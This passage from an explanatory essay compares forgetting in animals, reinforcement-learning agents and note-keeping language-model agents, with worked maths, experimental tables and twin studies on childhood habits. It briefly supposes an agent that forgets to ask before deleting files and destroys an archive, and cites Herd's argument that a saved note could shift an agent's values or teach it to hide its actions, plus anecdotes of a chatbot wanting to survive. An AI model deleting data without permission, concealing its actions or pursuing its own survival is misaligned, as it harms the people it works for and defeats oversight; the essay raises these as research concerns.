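| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 | about 7 |
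| 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | less than 1 |

If nothing drifts, she should average all her drives equally. Each new drive then counts for less and less in the average, and K approaches zero.

Discounting too fast or too slowly increases her error. If drift is slow (q = 0.01) and she uses the weight suited to fast drift, her error variance is 0.46 instead of 0.105. If drift is fast (q = 1) and she uses the weight suited to slow drift, it is 5.57 instead of 1.62. Richards and Frankland cite a model of learning in flies with the same pattern, in which quick forgetting earned the most reward when the right answer changed often, and slow forgetting earned the most when it changed rarely.

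Now suppose the woman works from home for 100 days. She learns nothing about the drive, so her estimate should stay the same while her uncertainty grows. With q = 0.01, P rises from 0.105 to 1.105, and her next drive gets a weight of 0.52 instead of 0.095.

If an agent has learned to ask before deleting files, later training that never involves files is like those 100 days, because it provides no evidence that asking has become less useful. At most, it gives the agent a reason to adjust quickly when it next gets feedback about files. If the habit fades before then, the mathematics of discounting doesn't justify the loss.

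### Adapting without forgetting

Discounting an old observation is also different from forgetting it. In this example, the woman has discarded the list of her past drives, but her estimate and her uncertainty about it contain all the information from those drives that would help her predict future ones.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, offer a definition of forgetting that makes this distinction precise. A learner that trains on outcomes drawn from its own predictions receives no new information, so on average its predictions should stay the same. If they shift, the learner has lost something it had. Their test has four steps:

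1. Record the learner's predictions about the future.
2. Make many copies of the learner, and train each copy for k steps on outcomes drawn from its own predictions.
3. Average the predictions of the copies.
4. Measure how far this average is from the original predictions.

In symbols, the learner's propensity to forget at time t is

Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*)

Here q stands for the original predictions (not the drift variance), qₖ* for the averaged predictions after k updates, and D for a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, such as KL divergence.

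For example, a learner predicting coin flips starts as if it had seen one head and one tail. After seeing two heads, it predicts heads with probability 3/4. In the test, three quarters of its copies see another head and raise that probability to 4/5, and a quarter see a tail and lower it to 3/5. The average is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before the test, so the learner has forgotten nothing even though every copy's prediction changed.

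Another learner makes the same prediction but discards one stored head before each update. Its copies move to 3/4 after a head and 1/2 after a tail, for an average of 11/16, or about 69%. Its prediction has shifted without any new evidence, so it has forgotten.

Sanati and colleagues prove that a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly always passes this test, even if its model of the world is wrong. The changes in different copies cancel out, as they did for the first coin learner. They also cancel out in the driving example, because the running estimate is what Bayes' rule gives for a drifting quantity. So the woman forgets nothing in this sense, even when q is 1 and each drive loses most of its influence within a day.

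A learner can pass the test and still predict badly. A Bayesian learner that is certain the drive never changes forgets nothing, but it gives all its data equal weight, so it predicts badly in a growing city.

The definition also covers only what affects a learner's behaviour, so the test can't distinguish erasure from inaccessibility.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. Sanati and colleagues found some forgetting in every setting they tried. In reinforcement learning, they studied a network that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by estimating the future reward of each action. Over ten training runs, the network's propensity to forget rose and fell with the errors in those estimates. They interpret this as the agent using forgetting to make room for new knowledge. But large errors also cause large changes to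 the weights, which could produce the same pattern even if forgetting had no benefit.

They also varied the size of the buffer that stored the agent's past experience for training. With a small buffer, forgetting was high and unstable. With a very large one, the agent trained on outdated experience, forgot a moderate amount and learned less efficiently. Performance was best with a buffer size in between, where forgetting was also under control. In another test, they slowed the updates to the network's training targets so much that it forgot little but failed to learn. These results suggest that very little forgetting can be a sign that an agent has learned very little, but they do not show that forgetting improves performance.

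The results outside reinforcement learning are more favourable to forgetting. Small networks learned to fit a curve fastest with an intermediate amount of forgetting. On a standard set of images, the most accurate types of network forgot more than simpler ones. But those networks differed in their whole design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of forgetting.

Since the theorem shows that an ideal learner can adapt to change without forgetting, a changing environment alone does not justify forgetting. The justification has to come from some limit on the learner.

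### The case from limited capacity

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) base the case for forgetting on an agent's limits. They judge an agent by its average reward over an endless future, given a cap on how much computation it can use at each step. Such an agent has to choose what to keep. An agent with unlimited computation and memory would gain nothing by forgetting, because it could keep its entire history and retrain from scratch after every observation.

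Limited capacity can make forgetting worthwhile even if the environment follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow one pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a small network with room for only one does better to relearn the right pattern each time the season changes.

They divide the error caused by limited capacity into two parts. In a simplified setting where the process is statistically stable over time,

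error = I(future; old state | new state, new observation) + I(future; new observation | new state)

I(A; B | C) is how much information B gives about A to someone who already knows C. The agent's state is whatever it has retained. The part that contains the old state is forgetting, the useful information that the agent had and lost. The part that contains only the new observation is what the paper calls implasticity, the useful information that the agent failed to take in.

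Because both parts add to the error, forgetting helps only when it makes room for something more useful. Suppose an agent can remember only one door code, and tomorrow it has a 20% chance of needing its old code and an 80% chance of needing a new one. Overwriting the old code with the new one lowers its chance of being locked out from 80% to 20%. With room for both codes, it would never be locked out, so forgetting is the better choice only because the agent's memory is limited.

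Kumar and colleagues conclude that losing information that will never be needed again does no harm, and that losing even recurring information can be acceptable if the agent relearns it quickly. For example, a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it for a year-long project.

Relearning is less reassuring when a single mistake can do serious harm. A finite period of bad performance, even one lasting 10,000 steps, has no effect on an average over an endless future. An agent could forget to ask before deleting files, destroy an archive and then relearn the habit. Its developers would probably consider that forgetting harmful, but it wouldn't lower the agent's average score as long as later rewards were unaffected.

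A simulation in *What should we forget?* (Li, 2025) suggests that limited capacity may not be enough to make forgetting worthwhile. It compared ways of storing experience in an associative memory, a network that returns a response when given a cue. The network had to learn six kinds of response from many corrupted examples. When it stored every example, false links built up until 14.8% of its possible responses were false alarms. Grouping examples that called for the same response and discarding their differences kept false alarms near 0.01%.

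But if false alarms and missed responses counted equally, storing everything still gave the lower total error, because grouping also lost useful detail. Grouping had the lower error only when a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss and the network had seen about 1,500 examples. At the highest load, its error was then 0.057, compared with 0.123 for storing everything.

Brains may not be short of space. Richards and Frankland reject the idea that people forget to make room, and estimate that a tenth of the neurons in a human brain could store about a billion separate memories. This is a problem for the capacity argument if capacity means storage. But Kumar and colleagues distinguish the physical size of a memory from the amount of information an agent can use, which is often far smaller. In the reversal experiments, the mice with few new neurons probably had plenty of room for the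 new platform position, but their memory of the old position interfered.

The argument from overfitting is even harder to explain by a lack of space. Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, argue that this kind of forgetting is most useful when capacity is *plentiful*. They propose that during sleep and rest, the outer layer of the brain, the neocortex, gradually removes details from its memories that do not help to predict outcomes. They call this predictive forgetting. It rests on a mathematical result about the gap between a learner's performance on familiar and new examples. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most about

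√((I(X; Z | Y) + C) / n)

X is the original experience, Z is the memory of it, and Y is the outcome to predict. I(X; Z | Y) measures the detail in the memory that is irrelevant to the outcome. C reflects the complexity of the system that forms the memories, and n is the number of examples. Removing the irrelevant detail lowers this limit.

Fountas and colleagues tested the idea with networks that classified images. Training on compressed memories made little difference when each memory consisted of fewer than 64 numbers, because they had no room for irrelevant detail. When each memory had 256 numbers or more, networks trained on the raw memories memorised noise, and networks trained on compressed memories classified new images more accurately.

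As the amount of data, n, grows, the gap shrinks and forgetting helps less. A learner that could weigh each detail by its reliability would not need to delete any, and Richards and Frankland note that techniques like weight decay can be understood as approximating Bayesian learning. Fountas and colleagues allow that the hippocampus may keep details the neocortex discards, so the brain as a whole may not delete them either.

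### Benefit or side effect

Forgetting could help animals in some situations but exist for other reasons. New learning may disturb the connections that hold old memories, which psychologists call interference, or those connections may decay on their own. In either case, the benefits in reversal experiments would be a side effect.

The main argument against this is that animals have active processes that speed up forgetting, and that blocking these processes extends memory. But they may have other purposes. The protein Rac1, for example, promotes forgetting but also helps cells move and divide. New neurons may be valuable because they help the animal learn, with the loss of older memories as a side effect.

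Richards and Frankland even cite a result that fits the side-effect view rather well. Rats forgot a maze more slowly when researchers blocked a type of receptor that lets nerve activity change the connections between neurons. Richards and Frankland suggest that random activity normally weakens these connections gradually. If so, some forgetting is just a side effect of noise in a brain that has to remain able to learn.

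Anderson and Schooler's finding is better evidence that forgetting serves a purpose, because it links the course of forgetting to the need for information. But many processes produce a similar curve. If each memory decays at its own constant rate, average retention falls steeply while the fragile memories disappear, then more slowly once only the durable ones are left.

Good evidence shows that animals can regulate how fast they forget, and that faster forgetting helps when an old answer becomes wrong. The evidence that forgetting evolved *because* it helps is much weaker. A better test would give two groups of animals the same amount of new learning but make the old information obsolete for only one of them. That group should forget faster if forgetting is adaptive, but both should forget at about the same rate if forgetting results only from interference or decay. The empty-box experiment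 doesn't settle this because the comparison mice had a different amount of new experience.

Fountas and colleagues also predict that each act of recall compresses a memory further, which could help distinguish between the explanations. Of two memories of the same age, the one recalled more often should have lost more incidental detail while keeping what helps to predict outcomes. Decay with time alone would affect both memories equally. If recall simply strengthened memories, the one recalled more often should keep more of everything. The researchers also expect the effect to weaken when a task requires the details.

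The Harvard students who practised retelling "The War of the Ghosts" only partly fit this prediction. They made more inferences, as one might expect if recall moves a memory towards its general meaning, but their accuracy also improved. The experiment did not separate details that mattered to the plot from other details.

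## Agents that store past episodes and agents that regenerate them

A treatment that stops an animal from forgetting may also change the animal in other ways, which makes it hard to tell whether the forgetting was useful. With a simulated agent, researchers can delete one memory and leave everything else unchanged. They can also build agents that treat memory as either storage or reconstruction. Some agents store past episodes and look them up, while others generate imitations of past experience and train on those.

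### A maze agent with limited room

Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, tested whether forgetting improves decisions, an idea Richards and Frankland had defended earlier. Their agent searched a 20 × 20 grid for a reward that never moved. Each attempt started on a random square and lasted at most 250 steps. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the reward and lost 0.01 for every other step. There were four grids, one open and three with walls.

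The agent does not learn a policy in its weights. It keeps a table of what happened after each action:

1. After each attempt, the agent works out the return for every step it took. This is the total reward that followed, with each further step of delay reducing a reward's value by 2%.
2. It files the return under the square and the action, replacing any older return for the same pair.
3. On the next attempt, it looks up its current square. If that square has no entry, it uses the entry with the most similar code. (A square's code is a list of numbers that represents it.)
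4. It picks an action at random, favouring those with higher returns. The probability of an action is e^(its return), divided by the sum of e^(return) over all four actions.

For example, if the returns are 8 for up, 6 for right and 0 for the other two directions, the agent goes up about 88% of the time.

To make the agent forget, the researchers capped the number of squares in the table. Once the table was full, each new entry overwrote the least recently updated one.

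The effect depended on whether an agent had structured codes, which were similar for neighbouring squares, or arbitrary codes, which were no more alike for neighbouring squares than for distant ones. When the table had room for every square, both kinds of code worked equally well because the agent always found an exact match.

With structured codes, agents in most of the grids did best when the table held only 60–70% of the squares, though the improvement was modest. At 25%, performance fell in the three grids with walls but did not fall significantly in the open grid. With arbitrary codes, any limit made performance worse, and at 25% the agent did little better than one that moved at random.

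Forgetting could help because some entries were misleading. Suppose the agent steps towards the reward but then wanders, taking 60 steps to get there. It stores a return of about 2.6 for that good first step. Another time, it steps away from the reward from the same square but happens to arrive in 10 steps, and stores a return of about 8.1. When it next visits the square, it will choose the worse of these two actions more than 99% of the time. If the agent had forgotten the square's entry, it would have used a neighbouring square's, which might have come from a more direct trip. Sharing entries also made the agent's choices in neighbouring squares more consistent. Its paths became significantly shorter when the table held between 50% and 75% of the squares.

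The benefit of forgetting also depended on which entries the agent lost. When the researchers deleted entries at random, more forgetting always meant worse performance. Overwriting the oldest entries tended to spare those for the gaps between walls and the squares near the reward, because the agent passed through these places often.

We suspect that much of the benefit of forgetting comes from this agent's crude use of its table. It keeps only the latest return for each action and consults one entry at a time. An agent that averaged over several visits, or several neighbouring squares, might choose just as consistently without deleting anything. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards acknowledge that a system with better control over storage and recall might match theirs without forgetting. The case for forgetting here depends on a limit of the learner, as it does in the theorem of Sanati and colleagues.

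### Replacing an outdated cue

The reward never moved in the maze experiment, so the experiment did not test what happens when a memory becomes wrong. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed tasks in which memories repeatedly become wrong. In their Endless T-Maze, an agent sees a left or right cue at the start of a corridor and must turn that way at the end. Each new corridor has a new cue that replaces the old one. The agent must get every turn right to succeed, so an agent that guessed would complete three corridors about one time in eight.

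The memory in these tests is a running state that the agent carries from step to step while its weights stay fixed. The researchers compared four ways of maintaining it:

- **LSTM (long short-term memory)** updates its state by the rule: new state = f × old state + i × new content. The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, afresh at every step. It can therefore learn to keep f near 1 along a corridor and drop it towards 0 when a new cue appears.
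- **Fast and Forgetful Memory** keeps a set of traces that fade exponentially.
- **Stable Hadamard Memory** learns which parts of its state to strengthen or weaken.
- **GTrXL** is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps its earlier internal states in a cache and learns which of them to attend to.

They also tested an agent with no memory. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs for some of the longer corridors.

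| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, always 10 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10, always 10 steps | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1, random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3, random length up to 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10, random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

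Fast and Forgetful Memory gave the most informative result. It could hold a single cue along a corridor of unpredictable length, but it failed completely when it had to replace cues in such corridors. Its steady fading seems to work only when the timing is regular. The LSTM agent succeeded in both conditions. A similar network without the LSTM's gates succeeded in only a few settings, which supports the researchers' view that a learned, adjustable way of discarding information explains the difference.

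The transformer did no better than guessing even with one corridor, where it had nothing to replace. The researchers suggest that it trains unstably when rewards are rare, so we can learn little from its failure about whether transformers can update a memory.

In the T-Maze, the agent only has to replace the old cue, because it will never need that cue again. In a second task, Color-Cubes, the agent must also keep information that is useless now but may matter later. It has to find a cube of a given colour on a small grid while other cubes jump to new positions, and a cube that was irrelevant may become the next target. In the easiest version, with a single cube, the LSTM agent scored 0.52 and the other three agents with memory scored 1.00. In both harder versions, every agent scored 0.00, and none learned to keep information it might need later.

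Replacing a cue is a justified revision, like the man's response to learning that his bus had been cancelled. An agent that stops asking before it deletes files has usually received no new information that would justify the change.

### Training on imitations of the past

Knowledge stored in an agent's weights is harder to protect than entries in a table. Training a network on something new can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. The simplest remedy is replay, in which developers train the network on past experience alongside the new material. But they must store the old data, which may take up a lot of space or contain private information.

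*Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) describes a way to avoid storing it. The system has two networks, a solver that performs the tasks and a generator that produces imitations of their inputs. When a new task arrives, training proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the current solver and generator.
2. Have the old generator produce imitation inputs from earlier tasks, and record how the old solver responds to them.
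3. Train the new solver on a mixture of real examples from the new task and these imitations with their recorded responses.
4. Train the new generator on the same mixture of inputs, so that it can imitate the new task as well as the old ones.
5. Discard the old copies, and repeat when the next task arrives.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the quantity that the new solver minimises:

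loss = r × (error on new examples) + (1 − r) × (disagreement with the old solver on imitations)

The number r, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between learning the new task and preserving the old ones. With r = 1, the solver trains only on the new task and has no protection against forgetting the old ones.

In this system, reconstruction prevents forgetting, whereas in the human cases it usually appears as a way of coping with what has been lost.

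Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-Rehearsal*, applied the method to reinforcement learning. Their system learned three Atari games in turn: Road Runner, Boxing and James Bond. A fresh short-term network learned each game by trial and reward. A long-term network then trained on real screens from the new game to copy the short-term network's estimates of how much reward each action would bring. At the same time, it trained on generated screens from the earlier games. The researchers kept the two networks separate because reward estimates keep shifting while an agent learns a game, which would have disrupted what the system had learned from earlier games. Without this separation, the system learned new games more slowly and scored lower.

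| Training method | Road Runner | Boxing | James Bond | Long-term storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | −13 | 619 | 0.007 GB |
| Replay of stored screens | 26,486 | 85 | 548 | 7.063 GB |
| Replay of stored screens, compressed and limited in number | 16,348 | 80 | 511 | 0.024 GB |
| Replay of generated screens | 22,042 | 82 | 468 | 0.023 GB |
| A separate network for each game | 29,463 | 88 | 645 | not applicable |

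Generated replay kept all three scores above those of human experts, which were 7,845, 4 and 407. Stored replay did somewhat better but needed about 300 times the space. With roughly the same space as generated replay, it preserved less of the network's skill at Road Runner. Stored replay was therefore better when space was plentiful, and generating replay was mainly a way to save space. Both kinds of replay may also have hindered learning of the newest game, James Bond. The network without replay had the highest score of the four on that game, although scores varied enough between attempts that the difference is uncertain.

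The generated screens were visibly worse than real ones. To measure how much worse, Atkinson and colleagues used them to teach a network that had never played. A network that learned all three games from real screens scored 23,660 on Road Runner, but one that learned from generated screens scored 747. Generated screens were good enough to preserve a skill but not to teach it, because a network that already plays well needs only enough examples to stop its responses from drifting, while a new one has to learn every response from the examples.

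Much of what the system retains after generated replay is in the solver's weights, and the imitations help keep it there. So good scores don't show that the generator holds a good record of the past.

### Copies of copies

Atkinson and colleagues then extended the sequence to six games. Scores on the earlier games gradually declined under generated replay, but not noticeably under stored replay. Since the two methods differed only in the screens they used, the researchers attributed the decline to the generator. They ran this longer experiment only once per method because it took so much computing time.

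A generator that trains on its predecessor's output inherits its predecessor's errors and adds its own, much as each person in Bartlett's chains of retellings did. This happens even if every generator does its job as well as possible. Suppose the first generator in a series produces men's heights with exactly the right average, 170 cm, and the right variance, 100. It produces 100 heights, and the second generator copies the average and variance of those. The third does the same with 100 heights from the second, and so on. A sample of 100 rarely has exactly the right average, and its variance around its own average is typically 1% too small. After k rounds of copying,

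expected variance = 100 × 0.99^k

expected squared error of the average = 100 × (1 − 0.99^k)

After 10 rounds, the variance has fallen to about 90 and the average is typically off by 3.1 cm. After 50 rounds, the variance is about 61 and the average is typically off by 6.3 cm. The imitation men have become too similar in height, and very tall and very short men are much rarer than they should be.

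Even a little real data limits the damage. If 10 of the 100 heights in each round are new measurements of real men, the variance settles at about 95 and the typical error of the average at about 2.2 cm. An agent that uses generated replay can't limit the damage this way for old tasks, because it no longer has their real data.

In the Atari experiment, random sampling was probably a minor problem, since the generator trained on up to 250,000 imitations at a time. The greater problem was that the generator could not reproduce the screens well. After six games, its images of Road Runner had been copied five times. If each copy preserved 95% of the detail that matters for play, about 77% would remain after five.

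Researchers have tried to improve the generated copies or reduce how much has to be generated. *GRIm-RePR* (Atkinson, 2019) aims to improve the generator by giving it information about which features of the screen are useful, such as the moving characters. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* describes another variant that builds the generator into the main network and replays the network's internal representations.

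### The same idea in a model of human memory

Neuroscientists have proposed that people's brains do something similar. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) models the hippocampus as a network that stores an event after one exposure. Random activity makes this network replay stored events, which train a second network representing the neocortex. The second network gradually learns to rebuild an event from part of it. Once it does this well enough, the brain no longer needs the original trace in the hippocampus.

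In an extended version of the model, the hippocampus stores a general description of the event together with whatever the neocortex failed to predict. If someone sees a strange animal in a forest, the hippocampus keeps details of the animal and relies on general knowledge for most of the trees. The model combines an archive with reconstruction, which Sarah Robins argued any account of misremembering must do.

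Spens and Burgess extended the model to stories in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, with a language model as the neocortex. In one of their 500 stories, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. The hippocampus stored only a compressed gist of the story, and the version rebuilt from it added that Jane got lost on the way to the office. Spens and Burgess then trained the language model on rebuilt versions of the stories. Before this training, it answered that traffic had made Jane late, and afterwards it correctly answered that she had overslept. As it trained further on new stories, it forgot Jane's, and eventually it continued the story's opening line with Jane saving up for a house.

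The example makes memory look worse than the full model would, because the researchers left out the surprising details that the hippocampus would normally keep. It still shows that a network can learn the main fact of an event from an inaccurate reconstruction.

Replay serves a different purpose in these models than in Atkinson and colleagues' system, where the Atari player learns new games from real screens and uses imitations to protect its memory of old ones. In the story model, replay carries new memories into the neocortex, and nothing protects the older ones there. Spens and Burgess acknowledge that the language model forgot older memories faster than people would, and suggest that the neocortex may protect its memories by replaying its own output. If so, generated replay would help explain why people forget so gradually.

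The evidence that brains replay generated examples rather than stored ones is still indirect. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* simulated the visual system and replayed typical examples of each category to it instead of particular images. It concludes that people probably replay imagined examples when they consolidate knowledge of categories, but a simulation can show only that this would work. Atkinson and colleagues modeled their short-term and long-term networks on the hippocampus and the cortex, so the networks' resemblance to the brain is also partly by design.

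### Agents that keep notes

A language-model agent can keep its memories in plain text. Suppose that one such agent, while tidying a company's files, learns that it must ask Maria before deleting anything from the archive. A typical memory system might handle this in four stages:

1. **Saving.** The agent, or the software around it, writes a note: "Ask Maria before deleting archive files."
2. **Summarising.** When the notes become too long, the agent replaces several of them with a shorter text, such as "Be careful with company files."
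3. **Retrieving.** When a new task arrives, the software turns the task and the notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It copies the notes closest to the task into the text that the model is processing.
4. **Dropping.** The software deletes notes that are old or that the agent seldom uses.

The agent could forget Maria's rule at any of the last three stages. If the software deletes the note, the rule is erased. If the next task is "free up some disk space" and the software does not select the note as relevant, the rule is still stored but inaccessible. Summarising is harder to classify, because the agent keeps a note about the subject but loses the instruction.

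The file-tidying agent retrieves notes much as the maze agent searches for the most similar code. The maze results suggest that a note is safe to drop when a similar note would lead to the same action. The maze agent could lose entries because the entry for a neighbouring square usually led to a good move. But if the file-tidying agent lost its note to ask Maria about a folder, a note about another folder would not replace it.

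Retrieval also behaves differently from memory in weights. In the comments on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), Gwern inferred that ChatGPT's memory of other conversations relied on retrieval and a written summary of the user, because users had reported that the model either knew something from another session or didn't, with nothing in between. If OpenAI had been training the weights on each user's conversations, the model would probably have shown vaguer traces of many sessions.

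Spens and Burgess compared the story model's recall when the store held nothing, only a gist, a gist with one or three surprising phrases, or the full story. Fuller records made recall more accurate but took more space, and the gist with added phrases fell in between. However, they were measuring how closely the model reproduced a story, so a summary could still help an agent that would otherwise be distracted by irrelevant detail.

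Fountas and colleagues have some evidence that compression can help in that way. As a language model reads, it keeps a cache of internal representations of the text so far. They added a small network that repeatedly rewrote this cache while the model, whose own weights stayed fixed, worked on mathematical word problems. The gap between its performance on training problems and on new ones stayed small, but it widened when they instead trained the model in the usual way, without rewriting the cache. The two systems also differed in which weights were trained, so compression may not explain all of the difference. The cache also differs from written notes because it exists only while the model is processing a particular text.

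Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues make the most direct case for decay in *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026). They propose that language models discount earlier evidence in a way that resembles human forgetting, and that this helps the models adapt. In their formula, a model raises its previous beliefs to a power γ, between 0 and 1, before it takes in new evidence. With γ = 0.5, a model that is 80% confident of one of two possibilities drops to about 67% before seeing anything new. They also propose a method that randomly selects items from the model's earlier context, with a probability that falls exponentially with age. According to the abstract, models' forgetting rates are consistent with human-like trade-offs, and the method improves reasoning over long tasks.

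The experiments do not test any of this. They evaluate a different method, Reflective Confidence, in which a model that becomes less confident while reasoning stops to check and correct itself. The method raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 80.4% to 84.6%, and it also helped with questions that draw on several documents and with writing code. But the paper reports no results for different rates of decay, no estimates of γ and no data from people. The improvement is evidence for self-correction, but we don't think the paper is evidence that decay helps.

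The benchmarks would also have been a poor test of decay. A mathematics problem does not change while the model is solving it, so the facts it states stay valid throughout. A fairer test would give an agent notes that go out of date at a known rate, and compare decay with keeping every note and with replacing a note only when new information contradicts it.

### When a note changes what an agent values

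The studies so far are about whether memory makes an agent more capable. Herd argues that memory can also change an agent's *effective* values (the values its behaviour actually serves), even without retraining. People pursue their values according to what they believe, so a new belief can change what they do. A child who cares about animals may become a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

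An agent could change in the same way. Suppose its training has made it helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on a problem, it concludes that "people" includes certain animals or AI systems, and saves that conclusion as a note. Whenever it retrieves the note, it may apply its old values to a much larger group and act quite differently, even though its weights, and in a sense its values, have not changed. Herd adds that an agent could also learn to hide its actions, and that developers would struggle to block such lessons without blocking useful ones.

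The argument seems sound as an account of what is possible, and it matters here because it describes a change in dispositions without any forgetting. How often this happens is unclear. Herd's examples are anecdotes that Herd had not examined closely, such as ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd proposes giving agents a memory and tracking their beliefs in simulated text environments, which researchers could do without waiting for more capable agents.

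This kind of change should be easier to reverse than a change in the weights. If developers find and delete the note, the agent should go back to its earlier behaviour. This may fail if the agent has written other notes that depend on the deleted one, or if the developers have already trained the weights on what the agent did while it had the note.

An agent can also keep an exact log of everything it has read and written, alongside its notes and its weights. A person can keep a diary, but not a complete record of what they saw, said and thought. With a log, developers can check a summary against the original events and rewrite it if it omits something important, such as Maria's rule. The coffee maker who never noted the water temperature could not do this. Developers can also use the log for stored replay, which includes real examples of the earlier behaviour in later training.

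But keeping a log does not ensure that an agent will behave as it did before. The log might contain a hundred occasions on which the agent asked before deleting a file, yet the agent could still delete the next one without asking if later training has weakened the habit and those occasions aren't in its context. Squire's amnesic patients kept a habit without any memory of having learned it, whereas an agent could have a complete record of a habit it has lost.

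## Childhood dispositions in adult life

A child who says grace before every dinner may stop within a month of leaving home, or may still be doing it at seventy. The habit is a disposition rather than the memory of an event, whether it lasts or fades. This makes childhood the closest human counterpart to an agent's early training. Other people arrange much of a child's experience, and adult life then rewards different things.

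### Two stories about growing up

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, contrasts two accounts of whether childhood dispositions last into adult life. In the "continuous learning" story, people have an innate reward function that makes some thoughts and actions feel good and others bad, and they keep settling into whatever patterns suit it in their current surroundings. A girl learns what feels good around her parents, then around her friends, then as an adult, and patterns that stop being rewarding fade. In the "learn-then-get-stuck" story, she forms her patterns in childhood and keeps them whatever happens.

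Byrnes thinks continuous learning is usually the better account, because of what Byrnes calls "shaking the jar". Over a long life, people move house, change jobs and fall in love. They try many ways of behaving, at least briefly, and discover the ones that suit them, including some they didn't know about or found unappealing because of their childhood.

Byrnes's evidence for this varies in strength. Societies can change, as when Americans changed their opinions on gay marriage and took up mobile phones. But public opinion can shift partly because younger people replace older ones, and someone who starts using a phone needn't unlearn anything. Byrnes also notes that people can have very different personalities with their families and with their friends. This shows that they adapt to their company, but also suggests that an old pattern can survive in its old setting. Most of the case therefore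 depends on studies of how much upbringing affects adults.

Byrnes admits that some childhood phobias last into adulthood, and that regional accents generally do. Phobias may last because they keep people from experiences that could change them. A man who avoids dogs, for example, has few chances to learn that most of them are harmless.

### What twins reveal about upbringing

Behaviour geneticists divide the variance of a trait (how much people differ in it) into three shares. A is the share due to genes. C, the shared environment, is whatever else makes children from the same family alike. E, the non-shared environment, is whatever makes them different, including errors of measurement. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the effects simply add up, and both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings,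 then

correlation between identical twins = A + C

correlation between fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Doubling the fraternal correlation and subtracting the identical one leaves C.

In *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*, Koenig, McGue and Iacono (2008) studied female twins from Minnesota. At ages 14 and 18, one group answered nine questions about matters such as prayer and attendance at religious services. An older group answered the same questions at 20 and 25.

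| Age | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | C from the formula | C from the fitted model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.79) |
| 18 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.71) |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.49 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.30 (0.09 to 0.49) |

The model combines the data from both ages in each group, so its estimates can differ from the formula's. At 25 they differ a lot, and it is unclear how much family influence remained. But the decline in family influence with age was statistically significant, and it was steeper for attendance at services, where the estimated contribution of the shared environment reached zero by age 20. Parents can more easily make a child go to church than find religion important, which may be why their influence on attendance faded faster.

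The shared environment's influence on exercise also fades with age. *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* reports that it accounts for 51% of the variance in leisure exercise among boys and 62% among girls in childhood, 23% and 28% in adolescence, and about 4% in adulthood. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) found that the family's influence on political attitudes grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Genetic influence appeared only in the early twenties, among people who had left their parents' home.

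This is roughly what continuous learning predicts. While children live at home, their parents affect what is rewarding, and after they leave, their inherited preferences have more effect. However, *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* did not confirm its prediction that genetic differences in these attitudes would grow with age. For authoritarianism, the influence of the environment shared only by twins increased across the age groups instead.

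### What a near-zero average can hide

In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes puts C at about zero for nearly every aspect of adult personality. This doesn't show that nothing from a childhood home lasts, because C doesn't measure that.

A moderate effect can account for only a small share of variance, because variance is measured in squared units. If C is 4%, as for adult exercise, the standard deviation of the family effect is √0.04, or 0.2, of the trait's standard deviation. Someone whose home encouraged exercise one standard deviation more than average would exercise 0.2 standard deviations more as an adult.

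C also depends on how much families differ. If every family in a study teaches its children to read, the lesson may last for life and still contribute nothing to C. Byrnes therefore applies the near-zero result only to fairly common, middle-class ways of raising children, and thinks extreme neglect probably has lasting effects.

For some traits, the shared environment (C) still has a large effect in adulthood. Byrnes cites studies in which people's upbringing strongly affected which party or religion they identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were. Byrnes suggests that childhood sets a default, and people then find a place within it that suits them. Other research finds a wider influence. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* examined 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30, and found that both parents had non-genetic effects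 on most of the seven attitudes it measured. *It Runs in the Family* reports that the adoptive home strongly affected whether Swedish adoptees ran for political office. The researchers found this hard to reconcile with twin studies in which the shared environment had almost no effect.

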